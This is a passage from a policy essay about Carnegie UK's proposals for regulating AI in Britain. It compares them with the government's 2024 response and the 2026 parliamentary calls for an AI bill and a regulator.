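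Carnegie UK had argued that a duty focused on outcomes would keep up with technology. But Woods and Perrin's 2019 scheme would probably have missed private chatbots even without the government's changes, because it was also for social media and messaging services. A technology-neutral duty can still depend on a list of services that goes out of date. The 1974 Act has lasted better partly because it applies to work, whatever tools people use to do it.

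The duty's designers also doubt that the Act fairly tests their idea. In June 2023 Carnegie UK said that the Bill kept some of the systemic approach in its basic structure, but that following the precautionary principle throughout would have produced "a much simpler Bill". By 2024 Woods and Farthing were more critical of the Act's content-based duties, which a company can meet by handling particular material better, without reconsidering the design that spreads it.

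## Powers and money for regulators, and who is consulted

Carnegie UK agreed with ministers that a new regulator covering AI in every sector would cause confusion, and wanted each industry's regulators to keep the lead. These regulators could, for example, examine how companies assessed the risks of new software or used it to monitor staff. But Carnegie UK doubted that they had "either the resources or the powers" to cooperate as the white paper required.

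This position is slightly awkward, because any difficulty separate regulators have in cooperating and sharing evidence strengthens the case for a single AI regulator. Carnegie UK's proposed solution was to give the existing regulators more legal powers and more money.

### Powers to share evidence

In the white paper, the government pointed several times to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) as a way of coordinating regulators. Its four members are Ofcom and the regulators for data protection, competition and finance. Carnegie UK welcomed the forum and praised its research on algorithms, but said such collaboration was no substitute for a legal power to share information.

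Regulators often compel companies to hand over records, and the law may restrict who else can see them. Regulators can discuss a general worry about a product in a voluntary forum, but they may need a specific legal power to share the records behind it. Carnegie UK asked how regulators would be "empowered (or compelled)" to share what they learned. Compulsion goes further, because a regulator with only the power to share evidence can still withhold it.

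The data protection regulator might investigate how the imaginary warehouse scheduling tool monitors workers and obtain the supplier's test results, which show that the tool gives the fastest workers the most lifting. Meanwhile, HSE might be looking into a few back injuries at one warehouse, with no particular reason to suspect the software. If the data protection regulator cannot legally share the test results, HSE may treat the injuries as a local problem while other warehouses keep using the tool. The DRCF would not help much, because HSE is not a member.

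Carnegie UK relied on a House of Lords debate about the Online Safety Bill in May 2023, rather than a real case of evidence lost in this way. In the debate, the government resisted Lord Clement-Jones's amendment on cooperation. The minister, Lord Parkinson, said that the Communications Act 2003 already let Ofcom share information with other regulators, and gave three examples, all of them fellow members of the DRCF.

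Carnegie UK thought that links between one regulator and a handful of others would be too narrow for AI, because the same product might appear in many sectors. That seems right, although Lord Parkinson was defending a bill that gave Ofcom the main role. A broader power to share information might also make companies volunteer less to one regulator if they expected it to pass their records to several others.

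### Staff and fees

Carnegie UK contrasted the plans for AI with the preparations for online safety. The government had authorised Ofcom to recruit 300 people for this work, in addition to its staff of about 1,000. The Treasury was covering the cost until Ofcom could recover it from the largest companies through fees.

Carnegie UK suggested something similar for AI. The larger regulators would get a one-off funding increase to recruit at competitive rates, and would then charge AI suppliers for work on assessing and reducing risks. Vallance had noted that regulators found it hard to hire people with AI skills, and some, unlike Ofcom, had to follow public sector pay scales. Carnegie UK also wanted HSE to have enough money to enforce section 6 of the 1974 Act against AI suppliers.

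The comparison with Ofcom is rough. Parliament was giving Ofcom a completely new job, whereas under the white paper, regulators would apply five principles to industries they already oversaw. The comparison therefore doesn't show that each of them needed hundreds of extra people. But ministers clearly understood that new regulation costs money, and it was reasonable to ask why AI should be an exception.

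Fees would be harder to arrange than Carnegie UK implied. Ofcom can work out which companies the online safety law covers, but the government had declined to define AI rigidly, and there was no obvious list of AI suppliers to bill. In the warehouse example, the American model developer and the British software firm might both count as suppliers, and several regulators might want to charge them for examining the same product. Carnegie UK did not say how to divide the bill. Ministers would probably also need Parliament's authority to impose fees, though Carnegie UK was generally asking them to use existing law.

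The principle behind the fees is still sound. Without them, taxpayers pay to check products that other people profit from, and regulators have to compete for money with everything else the government funds.

### Who ministers listened to

Carnegie UK also complained that civil society, meaning charities, campaigners and other groups outside government and business, had been absent from Vallance's review and from the announcement of the AI summit planned for that autumn. It said the white paper contained only "scant references" to such groups but a good deal about industry's approval.

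Carnegie UK's most specific example was the Foundation Model Taskforce, a £100 million government project on the most advanced AI models. The call for participants invited only people with technical skills. Carnegie UK said the call seemed to have gone out in haste, as a Google form shared through the social media networks of the government's new AI adviser.

Few charities responded to the consultation. Of the 359 responses that the government analysed, 28 (about 8%) came from charities and campaign groups, and 169 (about 47%) came from industry bodies, trade unions and smaller firms. The interests within the larger group differ, since unions often want stricter rules on AI at work than employers do. Anyone could reply, so these figures do not show that ministers excluded anybody. Replying is easier for a company with a policy department than for a small charity.

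The UK government also spoke to 364 people through roundtables, workshops and other meetings. It used the roundtables to reach people it "might hear from less often", with sessions on marginalised communities, public trust and the views of citizens, and others for small businesses and open-source developers. But it did this after publishing the white paper, and Carnegie UK was objecting partly to who had shaped the paper. The complaint therefore applies more strongly to the taskforce and the drafting of the policy than to the consultation.

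Civil society groups attended the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, as Carnegie UK had asked, but there is no evidence that its request led to the invitations. When Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, introduced the government's response three months later, she named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the British approach. She also claimed support from leading voices in civil society, but did not name any.

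### Europe and America

Rishi Sunak told London Tech Week in June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Carnegie UK said that the European Union had settled its negotiating position on an AI Act that same week, including bans on several harmful or discriminatory uses. The position was the European Parliament's, and member states still had to agree to a final text. The Act became law in 2024. It sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI and prohibits a few.

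Carnegie UK wanted British policy to keep developing as other countries legislated, but did not ask Britain to copy the EU's AI Act. It warned ministers not to weaken data protection in the name of innovation. A product might be harder to sell in Europe if its maker could not show that it handled personal data properly.

Carnegie UK was more enthusiastic about the voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had published to help organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. It called the framework "elegant" and "simple", and thought HSE could have produced something similar if the government had asked and paid for it.

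Carnegie UK's preference for a voluntary framework was odd, because the charity is known for advocating statutory duties and a voluntary framework cannot compel companies to act. But it would have worked well alongside the 1974 Act by helping suppliers devise the tests that section 6 requires.

### What the government offered in 2024

The government's response of February 2024 covered most of these subjects, but met few of the requests in full:

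| What Carnegie UK wanted | What the government offered | Did this meet the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers for regulators to share evidence | A review of gaps in regulators' powers, and a steering committee of officials and regulators | Partly: it would look at powers but promised no new ones |
| More money for regulators and competitive pay | £10 million, and work on more flexible pay | Partly |
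| Fees on AI suppliers | No such scheme | No |
| More involvement for civil society | Consultation with civil society and others on a register of AI risks and on how to evaluate the policy | Partly |
| British guidance like NIST's | A similar framework "under consideration" in effect, with no commitment | Not yet |

The £10 million was a small sum for the job. The government had asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI, and an equal split would have given each about £700,000. Ofcom's 300 recruits would cost £21 million a year if each cost £70,000, a figure assumed here only for scale. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee also thought the money insufficient, "particularly when compared to even the UK revenues of leading AI developers", in a statement republished on the website Wired-Gov.

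Ministers were more willing to hire people centrally. The technology department had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at the new AI Safety Institute. It planned to have more than 270 in 2024.

The government suggested in the white paper that regulators share a central pool of AI experts. Most respondents to the question liked the idea, but regulators said they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields, so the government decided to spend the £10 million on those. This was sensible, and fairly close to Carnegie UK's view that expertise should stay with the regulators who know each industry.

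The steering committee was meant to help officials and regulators exchange knowledge and coordinate their work, which made it more like the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) than a power to share information. The DRCF got a pilot advice service for companies whose products fell under several sets of rules. The service might help a company comply, but the Health and Safety Executive would not necessarily learn from it what another regulator had found in the company's files.

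The available evidence does not support giving Carnegie UK much credit for any of this, because many other respondents raised the same problems. Nearly half of those who answered a question about applying the principles across different AI systems were worried about coordination or consistency.

### The due-regard duty and the missing AI bill

Most respondents to the government's question about the due-regard duty agreed it would strengthen regulators' mandates. But nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out, and around a third wanted further statutory measures, such as wider powers to investigate AI.

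Ministers expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, but said they would first assess whether it was necessary. In the meantime, they preferred principles with no legal force for their "critical adaptability".

Carnegie UK's points about powers and money suggest why the duty alone might have achieved little. For example, a regulator that must consider whether an AI system is fair cannot demand the company's test results unless another law allows it to.

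No government has since introduced the duty. Labour won the July 2024 election with a different plan, to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, the government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but more than two years later it had not produced an AI bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

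Ministers have not ruled out legislation. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to legislate.

The government has been readier to legislate on cybersecurity than on AI safety. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a peer complaining in June that ministers were bringing in cybersecurity law across sectors but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". Some of that law may affect AI companies. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to assess the protections proposed under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against evidence about how companies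 test models and report incidents. In November, the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

### Two calls for a regulator

The regulators' evidence supports much of what Carnegie UK said in 2023. Three of them appeared before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators had responsibilities covering AI, and they would need more funding and closer cooperation to deal with its harms to human rights. The regulators also warned that legal powers alone would not be enough.

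The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a conclusion that Carnegie UK had rejected. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which the committee published in September 2026, described the law as "patchy and confused" and objected that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The committee thought this left people who had been harmed without redress. It also complained that large developers could pass liability to the businesses using their systems, which were often less able to prevent the harm.

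The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for an AI bill and a single, independent oversight body. The body would take up public concerns about AI, monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The most dangerous uses would be illegal, and other high-risk systems would need approval in advance. Every company in the supply chain would have to take steps, according to its role, to prevent unacceptable risks. Rijo notes that the committee thought the EU's AI Act might be a useful starting point for those duties.

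Carnegie UK's worry about confusion still applies to this proposal. If a recruitment tool discriminated against applicants, both the new body and the equality regulator might want to act, and Parliament would have to decide which took the lead. But existing regulators had been trying to coordinate voluntarily for years, and cooperation was still one of their main difficulties, so it is harder to argue against a central body now than it was in 2023.

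In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a narrower statutory regulator, covering only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Relatively few companies develop such models, so this regulator would interfere less with the work of HSE or the equality regulator. It would target the developers that ministers had already found existing law covers poorly.

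The government currently relies on the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the institute's research but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release or reports of incidents afterwards. The committee identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, companies do not have to report incidents or have their safety claims independently checked, and the authorities lack the power to stop a dangerous release.

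Two of the committee's recommendations are close to Carnegie UK's earlier ideas. One is a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which resembles the duty of care that Woods and Perrin designed for social media. In the other, the committee asked ministers to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together, much as Carnegie UK had asked them to examine the bills of 2023 as a group.

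The resemblance does not show that the committee took either idea from Carnegie UK. The committee put less weight on a general duty than the charity had, listing it as one of five approaches that might all be necessary. The others were targeted regulation, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international agreement.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles of his own to MPs. Humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he called them the start of a conversation that Britain would lead during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He said they came from discussions with AI companies,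 the AI Security Institute and other leaders.

The following day, representatives of ten organisations wrote to Burnham asking for an AI bill and an independent regulator. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) says the government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November but had still not appeared. The signatories included Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and the Public Law Project, the sort of groups Carnegie UK had accused ministers in 2023 of overlooking.
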